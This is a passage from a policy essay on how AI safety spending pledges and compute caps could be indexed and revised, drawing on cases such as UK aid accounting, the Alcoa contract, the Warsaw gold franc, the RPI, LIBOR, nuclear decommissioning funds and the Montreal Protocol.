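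The official figures also include aid money that is spent at home. The committee's rules let governments count the cost of supporting refugees in the donor country for their first twelve months. In 2023 the United Kingdom reported aid of 0.58% of national income, but it spent about 28% of that money on refugees in Britain, which left only about 0.42% for everything else. Housing refugees is a good use of public money, but it doesn't fund clinics abroad. When the cost of housing them in hotels rose, the government could stay within its aid budget by cutting other programmes.

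A 2015 British law requires the government to spend 0.7% of national income on foreign aid, but a minister who misses the target only has to explain why to Parliament. The government reduced the share to 0.5% in 2021, and in 2025 it announced a further cut to 0.3% by 2027 to pay for defence. Setting a pledge as a percentage of income keeps it from shrinking relative to the economy, but the payer can still lower the percentage.

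AI companies could count the cost of safely running their current models toward a safety-spending pledge. OpenAI says that its new monitoring uses "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored", meaning the compute used to run the monitored models. Its 2023 pledge was also for 20%, but of a different base. If OpenAI monitored 30% of its compute, the monitoring would use 6% of the total, and the company hasn't said how much it monitors. The monitoring also protects against the models OpenAI is running now. It may be the company's best safety spending, but it won't fund research on how to control later models.

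It is also doubtful whether security should count as safety spending. Protecting a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) keeps the model from criminals, but it also protects the company's most valuable property, so the company would pay for much of it anyway. A pledge would be very easy to keep if it counted "safety-adjacent" work as well. Tech Brew reports that Altman told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

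A definition that covered only theoretical research would be too narrow, because it would exclude the testing that Altman and Brockman defended, which finds faults in real models. It seems better to list the eligible types of work and set a minimum or maximum share for each. For example, a 10% pledge might reserve at least four percentage points for research that the company publishes and at least two for independent researchers, and allow at most two for security and monitoring. These limits would stop new monitoring from displacing research in the way that refugee costs displaced other aid. An outside auditor could check the company's accounts against the list.

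The pledge should also name who gets the resources, because restricting a dangerous model doesn't by itself free compute for safety. In August 2026, before releasing Astra, OpenAI moved it to more secure computer systems after finding that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the number of chips assigned to models of that class fell by 59.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. But the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the reduction. Those figures imply that the total fell only about 2%.

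### When the base falls or grows too fast

When a company pledges a fixed share of a base such as revenue, its safety spending falls whenever the base does. In 2020, when the pandemic shrank the British economy, the government still spent 0.7% of national income on aid, but the sum fell from £15.2 billion to £14.5 billion, even though people in poor countries didn't need less help that year. Similarly, an AI company may need just as much safety work when its sales fall, because it still has its powerful models and may be tempted to release new ones with less testing.

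AI revenue could fall much faster than national income. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in 2026, according to Hindustan Times. The company had to buy at least $114.5 billion of computing from Google by 2033 and $110 billion from Amazon by 2036, whether or not it used the capacity. Amodei has said that a company could go bankrupt if it bought compute for tenfold growth a year and grew only fivefold. In a downturn, a company would have to pay its suppliers before it funded a voluntary pledge.

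A share of compute would hold up better than a share of revenue in such a downturn. The company would still receive the capacity it had ordered but have fewer customers for it, so it would lose little revenue by lending chips to safety researchers. It couldn't pay their salaries with spare chips, though, which is another reason to separate the two parts of the pledge. Not all of the compute is guaranteed either, since Anthropic can cancel a contract of up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI on 90 days' notice once the contract's initial periods end in early 2027.

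Very fast growth causes the opposite problem. Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, so a pledge of 10% of revenue would have risen from $39 million to $459 million. Suppose safety research employs 100 people at $1 million each and the budget grows twelvefold, but only 30 more qualified people are available. If the company had to spend all $1.2 billion on staff, it would pay about $9 million per person, and most of the new money would go to higher pay.

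The same question applies to Bengio and colleagues' one-third share. A third of Anthropic's estimated research compute comes to about $2 billion for the first half of 2026, or $4 billion a year. At $1 million per person, that would employ 4,000 researchers at a company that has 5,300 people. Some of the money could instead go to compute, university grants and training for new researchers. But grants and training take time to arrange, and a rule that forces the company to spend everything at once encourages waste and the relabelling of other work as safety work.

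### A floor and a share

One way to handle both problems is to promise whichever is larger, a minimum that follows researchers' pay or a share of average revenue over the past three years:

larger of F × (W_t / W_0) and s × (B_1 + B_2 + B_3) / 3

F is the minimum in the first year, W_t / W_0 is the growth in pay since then, s is the share, and the three B terms are the base in the last three complete years. The minimum keeps a core team employed. The average spreads booms and slumps over several years.

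The table assumes a minimum of $100 million, a share of 5%, and researchers who cost $1 million each at first and 10% more every year. It uses revenue as the base to show a severe slump. Revenue was $0.5 billion, $1 billion and $2 billion in the three years before the pledge. The numbers in brackets are how many researchers each sum could employ.

| Year | Revenue | 5% of that year's revenue | Minimum | 5% of three-year average | Sum under the rule |
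|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4 billion | $200m (200) | $100m | $58m | $100m (100) |
| 2 | $8 billion | $400m (364) | $110m | $117m | $117m (106) |
| 3 | $10 billion | $500m (413) | $121m | $233m | $233m (193) |
| 4 | $4 billion | $200m (150) | $133m | $367m | $367m (275) |
| 5 | $2 billion | $100m (68) | $146m | $367m | $367m (250) |
| 6 | $2 billion | $100m (62) | $161m | $267m | $267m (166) |
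| 7 | $2 billion | $100m (56) | $177m | $133m | $177m (100) |

The two methods cost almost the same over seven years, about $1.6 billion each. Under the simple share, the team grows to 413 people and then shrinks by more than four-fifths within two years. The rule always pays for at least 100 people, but it pays for about 9% fewer years of work in total because it spends more of the money later, when researchers are more expensive.

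Under the rule, the company has to pay while it is struggling to survive. In year 5 it owes $367 million, or 18% of its $2 billion revenue, so it would look for a way out of its promise.

It can avoid this by using one formula to pay into an independent fund and the other to spend from it. The company pays the fund 5% of its current revenue every year, and the fund spends what the rule allows. By the end of year 3, the fund has received $1.1 billion and spent $450 million, leaving $650 million, which is enough to cover the gap in years 4, 5 and 6. In year 7, ignoring interest, the fund is $27 million short, and the company has to add that much to keep the minimum. The money must be outside the company's control, as it is in some funds for dismantling nuclear plants, or managers and creditors will take it first when sales collapse.

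The fund also makes a three-year average workable for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue averaged $1.67 billion a year from 2023 to 2025, and 10% of that is $167 million. The company took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so a pledge based on that average would have cost it only 0.5% of those sales. If it had instead paid 10% of current revenue into the fund, the fund would already hold $3.3 billion, and the average would limit only how fast the fund spends it.

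Holding money back may be a mistake if dangerous systems are only a few years away. The fund in the example spends 41% of its income in the first three years, and the rest does nothing for safety in the meantime. The trustees could be allowed to spend faster on things that don't require hiring, such as compute for outside researchers, while keeping enough in reserve to pay the minimum for three years. At the end of year 3 in the example, they would keep about $440 million and release $210 million at once.

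## How indices in long contracts and treaties have failed

Drafters of long contracts and treaties have relied on indices for about a century. The five indices below seemed reasonable at the time, and each failed in a different way.

### Alcoa and the price of electricity

In 1967 Essex, which made aluminium wire, hired the Aluminum Company of America (Alcoa) to smelt its alumina, the raw material for aluminium, at a plant in Indiana. The contract ran until the end of 1983, and Essex could extend it to 1988. Judge Teitelbaum (1980), in *Aluminum Co. of America v. Essex Group, Inc*, set out how the companies divided the starting price of 15 cents a pound.

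| Part of the price | Cents per pound | What it followed |
|---|---|---|
| Demand charge | 5 | An index of construction costs |
| Fixed production charge | 4 | Nothing |
| Production costs other than labour | 3 | The US Wholesale Price Index for industrial goods |
| Labour | 3 | Alcoa's average hourly labour cost at the plant |

Essex also obtained a ceiling on the total price, at 65% of a published aluminium price. Alcoa wanted a profit of about 4 cents a pound, and both companies could expect the profit to stay between 1 and 7 cents. Both checked the wholesale index before agreeing to it, and Alcoa, advised by the economist Alan Greenspan, found that it had closely followed the plant's non-labour costs for many years.

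| Year | Wholesale index (1967 = 100) | Alcoa's non-labour costs (1967 = 100) | Alcoa's result per pound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 103 | 111 | 5.8 cents profit |
| 1973 | 126 | 147 | 4.5 cents profit |
| 1974 | 154 | 227 | 2.1 cents profit |
| 1976 | 182 | 353 | 0.3 cents loss |
| 1978 | 209 | 574 | 10.5 cents loss |

Electricity was the plant's largest cost after labour. From 1973, higher oil prices and unexpected pollution-control costs made electricity much more expensive, while the wholesale index, which covers all kinds of industrial goods, rose far more slowly. The market price of aluminium rose even faster than Alcoa's costs. In June 1979 Essex was reselling some of the aluminium for 73 cents a pound, having paid about 36 cents.

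Alcoa sued. Essex argued that Alcoa had accepted the risk of future price changes, as shown by a contract with a price ceiling and no floor. Judge Teitelbaum agreed that Alcoa had taken a risk, but only that its profit would vary within the expected range. In his view, both companies had made a mistake of fact in 1967 by believing that the index was suitable. He calculated that Alcoa would lose more than $60 million over the life of the contract and Essex would gain the same amount.

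He then rewrote the price as

lower of (ceiling) and (higher of original formula and Alcoa's cost + 1 cent)

Suppose the original formula gives 25 cents a pound, Alcoa's cost is 38 cents and the ceiling is 36 cents. Essex pays 36 cents, and Alcoa still loses 2 cents a pound. If the ceiling rises to 45 cents, Essex pays 39 cents, which is Alcoa's cost plus the one-cent floor on its profit. The price then follows Alcoa's cost, but Alcoa has less reason to save electricity because Essex pays the actual cost whenever the floor applies.

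According to *Application of the Doctrine of Commercial Impracticability* (Halpern, 1987), the legal historian John Dawson called the ruling "grotesque". *A Footnote for Jack Dawson* (White and Peters, 2002) summarises his three objections: the judge had imposed a new arrangement for future years that neither company had intended, given the companies leverage to use against each other until they settled, and excused them from negotiating over a risk they could have foreseen, even if not its size.

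Other scholars welcomed the ruling as a fairer way to share losses. The ruling was never fully tested because the appeals court urged the companies to settle, and they did. White and Peters find that American courts have since refused to rewrite contracts in this way, despite upheavals in the markets for gas, coal and electricity. In some coal contracts, the price clauses failed in the opposite direction and pushed prices well above the market price, and the buyers went to court and lost.

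The parties to an AI commitment should therefore write their own remedy into the agreement. A safety pledge tied to a general wage index could include a clause requiring them to renegotiate the formula if audited costs and the index drift more than 25% apart. For Alcoa, the gap was 17% in 1973 and 48% in 1974, so such a clause would have taken effect while Alcoa was still making a profit and the two companies had less to fight over.

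### The gold franc

The Warsaw Convention, a 1929 treaty on international flights, limited what an airline had to pay for lost cargo to 250 francs a kilogram. Flying was dangerous then, and the limit reassured investors who feared that one crash could ruin an airline. The Swiss delegate objected to using ordinary French francs because a French law could change their value at any time, so the delegates defined the treaty's franc as 65.5 milligrams of gold, nine-tenths pure. The French delegate thought this precaution unnecessary in a treaty meant to last a few years, but the treaty was still in force half a century later.

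The treaty's 250 francs contain 14.7 grams of pure gold, or 0.474 troy ounces. While the US government kept an official gold price, its officials used that price to convert the limit into dollars. At $35 an ounce, they set the limit at $7.50 a pound of cargo, and at $42.22, the official price from 1973, they set it at $9.07. But private traders had used a separate market price since 1968, and in 1978 the United States abolished the official price. The treaty still specified an exact weight of gold, and nobody could be sure how many dollars that meant.

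In 1979 Trans World Airlines lost four packages of coins and similar collectables belonging to the Franklin Mint. The packages weighed 714 pounds, and the Mint claimed $250,000. The table applies several conversions to that cargo, using prices from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trans World Airlines, Inc. v. Franklin Mint Corp.* (1984). The SDR, or Special Drawing Right, is a basket of currencies used by the International Monetary Fund.

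| Conversion | Limit per pound | Limit for the lost packages |
|---|---|---|
| Last official gold price, $42.22 | $9.07 | $6,476 |
| 17 SDRs a kilogram, March 1978 | about $9.50 | about $6,800 |
| Market gold price in March 1978, $182 | about $39 | about $28,000 |
| Lowest market price in early 1980, $490 | about $105 | about $75,000 |
| Highest market price in early 1980, $850 | about $183 | about $130,000 |

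An appeals court awarded the Franklin Mint $6,476 but ruled that American courts could no longer enforce the limit in future cases, because no US law gave a conversion rate. The Supreme Court disagreed and kept the limit at $9.07, by eight votes to one. The majority reasoned that using the market price of gold would turn every airline and shipper into a gold speculator. It also noted that $9.07 was close to the SDR figure, which several other countries had adopted. Justice Stevens dissented. He thought the treaty plainly chose gold as its standard, and that the majority had replaced it with a figure set by an airline and accepted by a regulator. *Franklin Mint Corporation v. Trans World Airlines, Inc*, a law-journal comment on the ruling, points out that $9.07 was the lowest amount the treaty could allow, so most of the risk stayed with shippers.

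The limit had lost most of its value long before 1978. For a 44-pound suitcase, it rose from $330 in 1934 to $400 in 1974, but by then it would have taken $1,215 to buy what $330 had bought in 1934. Two-thirds of the protection therefore disappeared while the official gold price still existed, because governments held that price down as other prices rose. Using the market price of gold in 1978 would have roughly restored the original protection. Consumer prices had risen by nearly 30% since 1974, so matching that protection would have required a limit of about $36 a pound, close to the $39 in the table. Less than two years later, using the market price would have made the limit several times too high.

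MIRI's proposed treaty counts chips in units of one H100, which raises a similar problem. The unit can outlast the product if the treaty records the chip's speed, just as the Swiss delegate insisted on recording the weight of gold. A rule based on the price of an H100 would become meaningless once nobody sold new ones, so it would need a named replacement from the start. (The treaty that later replaced Warsaw counts in SDRs and has its own procedure for updating the limits.)

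### The Retail Prices Index

The British government began selling bonds linked to the Retail Prices Index (RPI) in 1981. Many pension schemes and commercial contracts also raise payments in line with it. The RPI was the country's best-known measure of consumer prices, so few people had reason to choose another index.

One of its formulas has an upward bias. For some goods, statisticians divide each new price by the old one and take the ordinary average of the results. Suppose apples rise from £1 to £2 while pears fall from £2 to £1. The ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so the index rises by 25%. The next month both prices return to where they started, and the index rises by another 25%. It is now 56% higher, although nothing costs more than it did at the start. A geometric average, the square root of 2 × 0.5, would have shown no change in either month.

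The UK's Retail Prices Index (RPI) has tended to rise about one percentage point a year faster than better measures. The UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official statistics, withdrew its quality label from the RPI in 2013, but statisticians kept the RPI's formula, partly because so many contracts depended on it. In 2019 the authority announced a plan to calculate the RPI using the data and methods of the CPIH, a newer index that includes homeowners' housing costs.

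Because of a promise to bondholders, the UK Statistics Authority could not fix the Retail Prices Index (RPI) on its own. It needed the finance minister's consent for any fundamental change that the Bank of England judged seriously harmful to holders of certain bonds, according to a letter published by HM Treasury (2020). HM Treasury and UK Statistics Authority's *A consultation on the Reform to Retail Prices Index (RPI) Methodology* traces this requirement to just two bonds. The UK Statistics Authority's *Response to the joint consultation on reforming the methodology* records that the minister accepted the statistical case but refused consent until the last of these bonds matures in 2030. The repair will therefore come about 17 years after the authority withdrew its label from the index.

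The change will cost many pensioners and bondholders a lot of money. If the RPI rises by 3% a year and the CPIH by 2%, a £10,000 pension grows over twenty years to about £18,100 if it is linked to the RPI and £14,900 if it is linked to the CPIH. Actuarial Post's *DB pension members will be hardest hit by RPI decision* reports that members of defined-benefit schemes, which promise a set pension, will lose the most. Bondholders, who include many pension funds, also lose, and Pensions Age's *RPI to align with CPIH in 2030 at earliest* reports that the government won't compensate them. The trustees of three large company pension schemes challenged the decision in court and lost in 2022.

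Taxpayers gain, along with anyone who pays charges linked to the RPI. In *The long-run difference between RPI and CPI inflation* (2024), the OBR, Britain's official budget forecaster, calculates that RPI inflation half a point lower in 2029–30 would reduce that year's borrowing by £3.9 billion. It warns that this overstates the benefit, because investors have known about the plan for years and bond prices already partly reflect it. Investors who bought recently may therefore have paid less for their bonds, and they have a weaker complaint than a pensioner who has counted on RPI increases since the 1990s.

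Most contracts that use the RPI will need no amendment. Out-Law News' *Retail price index to be reformed by 2030, UK government confirms* explains that the CPIH will apply wherever a contract prescribes the RPI. But Pensions Age reports that statisticians will stop publishing the RPI's lower-level indices, so a contract tied to one of those will need a substitute.

Publishers of AI capability scores revise them far more often than Britain revises the RPI, and some of those revisions will correct real flaws. The party that profits from an error should have no veto over its correction. The parties can agree in advance on a one-time adjustment for any correction that would shift a lot of value. For example, if a correction lowers a wage index by 5%, they can multiply the pledge by 1/0.95 in that year and follow the corrected index afterwards.

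### LIBOR

The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) was an average of the interest rates at which large banks said they could borrow from one another. Lenders liked it because it followed their own borrowing costs. A bank that borrowed at LIBOR and lent at LIBOR plus 2% knew its margin, whatever happened to interest rates. In dollars alone, loans, bonds and derivatives (contracts whose payments depend on a rate or price) worth around $200 trillion came to rely on it.

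To set LIBOR, a panel of banks submitted estimates every working day. The administrator dropped the highest and lowest quarters and averaged the rest. This made cheating harder but didn't prevent it. Suppose 16 banks submit 3.00%, 3.01% and so on up to 3.15%. The middle eight run from 3.04% to 3.11% and average 3.075%. If the bank at 3.11% submits 2.99% instead, the administrator drops that estimate, but the middle eight then run from 3.03% to 3.10%, and the average falls to 3.065%. A trader with a three-month LIBOR payment on $10 billion gains or loses $250,000 from that drop of 0.01 percentage points.

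Traders did ask colleagues to skew the estimates this way, and sometimes colluded with other banks. During the financial crisis, some banks also submitted low figures because a high one would have suggested that other lenders thought they were unsafe. Barclays was the first to settle, in June 2012, and regulators eventually fined banks around $9 billion.

Reform reduced the cheating but exposed a deeper weakness, that banks had almost stopped lending to each other in this way. Andrew Bailey, then head of Britain's financial regulator, said in 2017 that the panel banks for one version of LIBOR had made just fifteen qualifying transactions in all of 2016. The banks based their other estimates on judgement. Bailey said he would stop pressing banks to submit estimates after 2021. Most versions of the rate ended in December 2021, and the main dollar versions lost their bank panel in June 2023.

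### Fallback clauses

Many older LIBOR contracts had a fallback clause, which says what to use if the index is missing. Drafters had in mind a computer failure lasting a day or two. A typical clause told someone to telephone several banks for quotes and, if that failed, to use the last published rate. After a permanent end to LIBOR, banks would have had little reason to answer, and a floating rate would have become a fixed one. If three-month dollar LIBOR had ended in December 2021, at about 0.2%, a bond paying LIBOR plus 1% would have paid 1.2% until it matured, even though LIBOR had actually risen to about 5.5% by mid-2023.

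The parties to many derivatives solved this by adopting a standard amendment, but a bond with thousands of owners was almost impossible to amend. Congress therefore passed the Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act in March 2022. The law did not change contracts that had a workable fallback. If a contract had no fallback, or had one that relied on polling banks, the law inserted a replacement rate chosen by the Federal Reserve. It also protected people from lawsuits for using that rate.

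The replacement is based on the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), which comes from actual overnight loans backed by US government debt. Those loans are very safe, so SOFR is usually lower than LIBOR was. To make up the difference, the law added a fixed amount equal to the median gap between the two rates over five years, which was 0.26161 percentage points for three-month contracts. If the SOFR-based rate is 5%, a borrower who used to pay LIBOR plus 2% now pays about 7.26%.

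The fixed amount makes SOFR equal to LIBOR only on average. In a banking crisis, LIBOR would have jumped as banks grew afraid to lend to each other, while SOFR might hardly move or might fall. Borrowers therefore gained some protection against crises, and lenders lost an index that followed their costs. No fallback could have avoided this entirely, because nobody publishes a trustworthy measure of a market with fifteen transactions a year.

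A contract tied to a detailed index is more likely to need its fallback. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the country's main price indices, advises that a detailed index may follow a particular cost more closely but is also more likely to have gaps or be discontinued. It tells drafters to include terms for both cases. An index of AI safety researchers' pay would be better targeted than one for all technical staff, but it might depend on a single survey firm staying in business.

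For an AI commitment, a fallback clause should cover at least these points:

- **The trigger.** The clause applies if publication stops for a stated period, or if a named independent body finds that the index no longer measures what it was chosen for. LIBOR still appeared every morning when it had very few transactions behind it.
- **The order of replacements.** A named second index comes first, then one chosen by an independent body, then a fixed schedule.
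- **The join.** The clause gives the method and the period for linking the old series to the new one.
- **The interim rule.** The clause says what applies while people argue about the replacement.

The interim rule matters most for a compute cap that should fall over time. If the parties keep using the last published value while algorithms improve threefold a year, the cap is nine times too high after two years, so developers would benefit from a long dispute. An interim schedule that cuts the cap to a third of its value each year would remove most of that benefit.

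A cap tied to developers' own reports of their largest training runs would be as open to manipulation as LIBOR was. Dropping the extreme reports would help about as much as it did with LIBOR's 16 banks, or less if only four or five developers reported. Computing records checked by an outside auditor would be safer.

### Nuclear decommissioning funds

American reactor owners must save money to dismantle their plants. Since 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has set the minimum with a formula, which spares owners a detailed estimate decades before the plant closes. For the largest reactors of the most common type, the pressurised-water reactor, the minimum is

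$105 million × (0.65L + 0.13E + 0.22B)

L, E and B are the costs of labour, energy and waste burial as multiples of their 1986 levels, and the weights are their shares of the total cost in that year. This formula is tied much more closely to the cost of the work than Alcoa's wholesale index was, because burial has its own term, which the NRC updates regularly.

The formula's weakness is its weights, which come from engineering studies of about 1980. Suppose that labour and energy now cost 2.5 times as much as in 1986, and burial 12 times as much. These figures are invented, but burial charges have risen much faster than wages. The bracket would then come to 4.59 and the minimum to $482 million. Burial would make up 58% of the minimum, compared with 22% in 1986.

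Owners facing such prices will try to bury less. If they have halved the volume by compacting or treating their waste, the real cost is about $343 million, and the formula's estimate is 40% too high. If they bury as much as before but the job takes 50% more labour than the old studies assumed, the cost is $567 million, and the formula covers only 85% of it. The formula can't reflect either change, because L, E and B measure prices and the quantities are fixed at their levels from around 1980. The NRC has dealt with part of the problem by publishing separate burial figures for owners who send waste to processing companies first.

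In 2008 a disposal site in South Carolina closed to most other states, leaving many reactors with nowhere to bury their more radioactive operating waste. The NRC kept using the site's burial price as a stand-in for those plants, even though they could no longer bury waste there.

In 2012 GAO compared the NRC's formula with detailed site estimates for 12 reactors. The formula covered only 57% to 76% of the estimated cost for five of them, and 84% to 103% for the other seven. The NRC says the formula should secure the bulk of the money early, and that site estimates will show how much more is needed. GAO objected that the NRC had never defined "bulk", which makes it impossible to judge whether 57% is enough.

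As a second check, the NRC requires owners to submit a preliminary cost estimate for the site about five years before they expect to close a plant, but that is late to discover a large gap. If the work costs $1 billion and the formula covers 57%, the owner has to find $430 million. Ignoring interest, that is $86 million a year over five years, compared with about $14 million a year over thirty.

An AI safety index with fixed weights for staff and computing would go out of date much faster than this one. Every two years, the parties could compare the index with what safety teams actually spend and reset the weights. They should also state how much of the cost the index is meant to cover.

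### What a test of past data would have caught

Most drafters test an index by checking whether it tracked its target in the past. The table shows how much this test would have helped in the five cases.

| Case | Type of failure | Would a past correlation test have caught it? | What could have caught it or limited the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcoa | A broken relation | No, the index passed | A clause triggered by a gap between index and costs |
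| Warsaw Convention | A unit that lost its meaning | Not in 1929, but later tests would have shown the loss of value | A replacement named in the treaty |
| Retail Prices Index | A known flaw locked in | No | A comparison with a better index, and a right to correct errors |
| LIBOR | Manipulation and discontinuation | No | A count of transactions, a check on who gains, and a fallback |
| Decommissioning formula | Ageing weights | Only in part | Regular comparison with new site estimates |

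The RPI would pass a correlation test almost perfectly. If one index always rises exactly one point a year faster than another, their correlation is 1, because a constant gap doesn't affect correlation. LIBOR would pass too, since a few hundredths of a point is tiny compared with ordinary movements of several points. A correlation test could show that the decommissioning formula and the estimates had both risen over the years, yet miss that one was little more than half the other, which is obvious from comparing their levels.

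The official price of gold stayed the same from 1934 to 1971 while other prices roughly tripled, so regular testing would have shown by the 1950s that the limit was losing value. No statistical test would have predicted that governments would abolish the official price.

Alcoa's case is the most worrying because the companies did what a careful drafter should do. Even the stricter Newell-Pizer condition, which compares surprises rather than trends, would have used data from years without an oil crisis. But the companies could have calculated the effect of a doubling in the price of electricity alone. If electricity made up half of the plant's non-labour costs and 3% of the wholesale index, those costs would rise by 50% and the index by 3%. This calculation requires only the weights of the two baskets, not their price history, so drafters can also use it for an AI index with only a few years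 of data.

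## Who changes the number, and by what procedure

Any index can fail, so a long commitment also needs somebody with the power to change its number. Much then depends on whether the procedure allows a change or blocks it when the other parties do nothing.

### Treaty limits that change without ratification

An ordinary treaty amendment needs ratification, meaning each country approves it through its own institutions. It binds only the countries that ratify it, and getting enough ratifications can take years. Some treaties have a faster procedure for changing numbers.

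The 1999 Montreal Convention, which replaced the gold-franc treaty on air travel, has the most automatic procedure. Every five years the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, calculates how much consumer prices have risen in the countries whose currencies make up the Special Drawing Right (SDR). If they have risen more than 10% since the last revision, ICAO announces an increase of the same percentage in the liability limits. The new limits take effect six months later unless a majority of member states object within the first three months. A 2024 ICAO letter, attached to the memo *Montreal Convention* (2024) from the airlines' trade association, IATA, lists the resulting limits so far. An airline can't avoid paying for a passenger's death or injury up to these limits.

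| Review | Inflation counted | Amount per passenger | In effect from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original treaty | – | 100,000 SDRs | 2003 |
| First | 13.1% | 113,100 SDRs | 30 December 2009 |
| Second | Too little for a change | 113,100 SDRs | – |
| Third | 13.9% | 128,821 SDRs | 28 December 2019 |
| Fourth | 17.9% | 151,880 SDRs | 28 December 2024 |

By 2024 the treaty had 140 member states, so 71 of them would have had to object to stop the latest increase. Fewer than that did, and in October ICAO confirmed the new limits in *Revision of limits of liability under the Montreal Convention of 1999* (2024). The inflation that was too small to trigger an increase at the second review still counted toward the next one, because ICAO measures from the last revision rather than the last review. If prices have risen by more than 30%, a third of the member states can also ask for an emergency revision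 before the five years end.

Five years is far too long to leave a compute cap unchanged. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by 10% in about a month.

Limits on shipowners' liability change by a slower procedure. Under the *Protocol of 1996 to amend the Convention on Limitation of Liability* (1996), a committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopts new limits by vote. Under a rule called tacit acceptance, member states count as having accepted the limits after eighteen months unless a quarter of them object. The limits take effect eighteen months after that, and every member is then bound unless it leaves the treaty.

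The committee must consider the damage from past accidents, changes in the value of money and the effect on the cost of insurance, and it must wait at least five years between changes to the liability limits. Under the text in Riigi Teataja, Estonia's official gazette, no limit may exceed its original amount plus 6% a year, compounded, or rise above three times the original amount.

In 2012 the committee raised the limits after 20 member states proposed an increase, citing past claims and inflation, according to IMO. The 51% increase took effect on 8 June 2015 (European Commission, *LLMC 1996 amendments entry into force (8/06/2015)*, 2016). The 6% rule would have allowed almost 150% by 2012, so it didn't constrain the increase. The ceiling may matter more in the long run. Growth of 6% a year reaches the ceiling's factor of three after about nineteen years, so the ceiling has been the tighter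 of the two since 2015. It doesn't rise with prices, so the limits will eventually start to lose value permanently unless states ratify a new treaty.

### How countries agreed to phase out CFCs faster

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is closer to what a falling compute cap would need. Its members have repeatedly tightened limits through decisions that bind all of them without ratification.

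*Article 2*, published by the UN Environment Programme, requires a country to submit a proposed change six months before a meeting. The members base their decision on regular assessments of the science, technology and costs. They must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, a change needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. It takes effect six months after the official notice goes out, unless the members choose another date. So far, the members have reached every decision by consensus.

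The table shows the results for the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and spray cans. The percentages are shares of each developed country's 1986 consumption.

| Version | Limit in 1994 | Limit in 1996 | Limit in 2000 | Binding on all members from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1987 | 80% | 80% | 50% | – |
| London, June 1990 | 100% | 50% | 0 | 7 March 1991 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 25% | 0 | 0 | 22 September 1993 |

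Within just over five years, the members turned a promise to halve consumption into a ban and brought the ban forward by four years. The London version loosened the limit for 1994 but made much deeper cuts afterwards. The consolidated *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) lists further adjustments in 1995, 1997, 1999, 2007 and 2018. The procedure was only part of the reason the limits tightened so quickly. By 1990 the evidence against CFCs was strong and chemical companies were developing substitutes, so most governments wanted to move faster, whereas nobody has a substitute for training compute.

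The shortcut covers only chemicals already on the treaty's lists. To add new ones, the London meeting had to adopt an amendment as well. The adjustments bound every member after about eight months. The amendment took more than two years to come into force, and then bound only the countries that had ratified it. Members of an AI treaty with the same design could lower its cap on training compute quickly, but adding a cap on the compute used to run models might take years. The drafters should therefore list every quantity they might later want to limit, even if some of the first limits are too high to affect anyone.

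The London meeting also changed who could block an adjustment. Originally the majority had to include countries that accounted for at least half the consumption of the chemicals, which gave the biggest users great power. The amendment text published by UNEP replaced this requirement with the two separate majorities. A compute treaty would face the same choice. Weighting votes by computing power would put the United States and China in control, while equal votes would let a hundred countries with hardly any AI chips set limits for the two that have most of them.

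Even this procedure is slow compared with AI progress. With six months' notice and then about eight months until the change binds, a new cap takes effect roughly fourteen months after someone proposes it. If progress is threefold a year, a cap that was right when proposed will be 3.6 times too high by the time it takes effect. The members can partly solve this by agreeing on a schedule of future cuts, as they did with CFCs.

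### The EU's stability reserve

The EU's carbon market adjusts the supply of allowances by rule, without a vote each time. Companies must hold an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. After the 2008 financial crisis they accumulated a large surplus, and the price collapsed. Since 2019 a market stability reserve has held allowances back from auction when the surplus is too large and released them when it is too small. Each year the European Commission publishes the number in circulation and applies these rules, which took their present form in 2023.

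| Allowances in circulation | Change in the amount auctioned over the next twelve months |
|---|---|
| Below 400 million | 100 million more |
| 400 to 833 million | None |
| 833 to 1,096 million | Less, by the excess over 833 million |
| Above 1,096 million | Less, by 24% of the number in circulation |

At the end of 2024 about 1,148 million allowances were in circulation. The Commission therefore withheld 24% of that number, or about 276 million, from auctions between September 2025 and August 2026.

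Lawmakers added the third row to remove a sudden jump in the number of allowances withdrawn. Before 2023, a surplus of 832 million allowances changed nothing, while a surplus of 834 million took 200 million off the market, so a tiny revision of the data could move prices. Now the reduction starts at zero and grows to 263 million as the surplus reaches 1,096 million. The 24% rule gives the same reduction at that point, so there is no jump where the two rules meet. The 10% trigger for air travel can have the same fault as the old rule, and so can any trigger in an AI commitment.

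The reserve is still subject to politics. In 2018, before it opened, lawmakers doubled the share it would withhold, from 12% to 24%, and they have since extended the higher rate to 2030. But they don't make the yearly decisions, and anyone who wants a different result has to get a new law passed.

A compute cap could use the same idea. An independent body would test the best model trained under the cap each year, and the cap would fall by a set fraction whenever the score rose above an agreed range. Nobody would have to estimate algorithmic progress. But the cap would fall only after somebody had trained a model that was too capable, so the upper end of the range would have to leave a wide safety margin.

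### What AI laws allow

Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change the 10^25 FLOP threshold by a delegated act, a regulation it adopts itself under authority from lawmakers. The Commission must first consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and can extend this by another three. Either can block the change or revoke the power altogether. The power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them opposes it.

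The Commission doesn't appear to have used this power, and the threshold is still 10^25 FLOP. Because the wording leaves it unclear whether the threshold should rise or fall, it also sets no clear test for when the Commission has waited too long.

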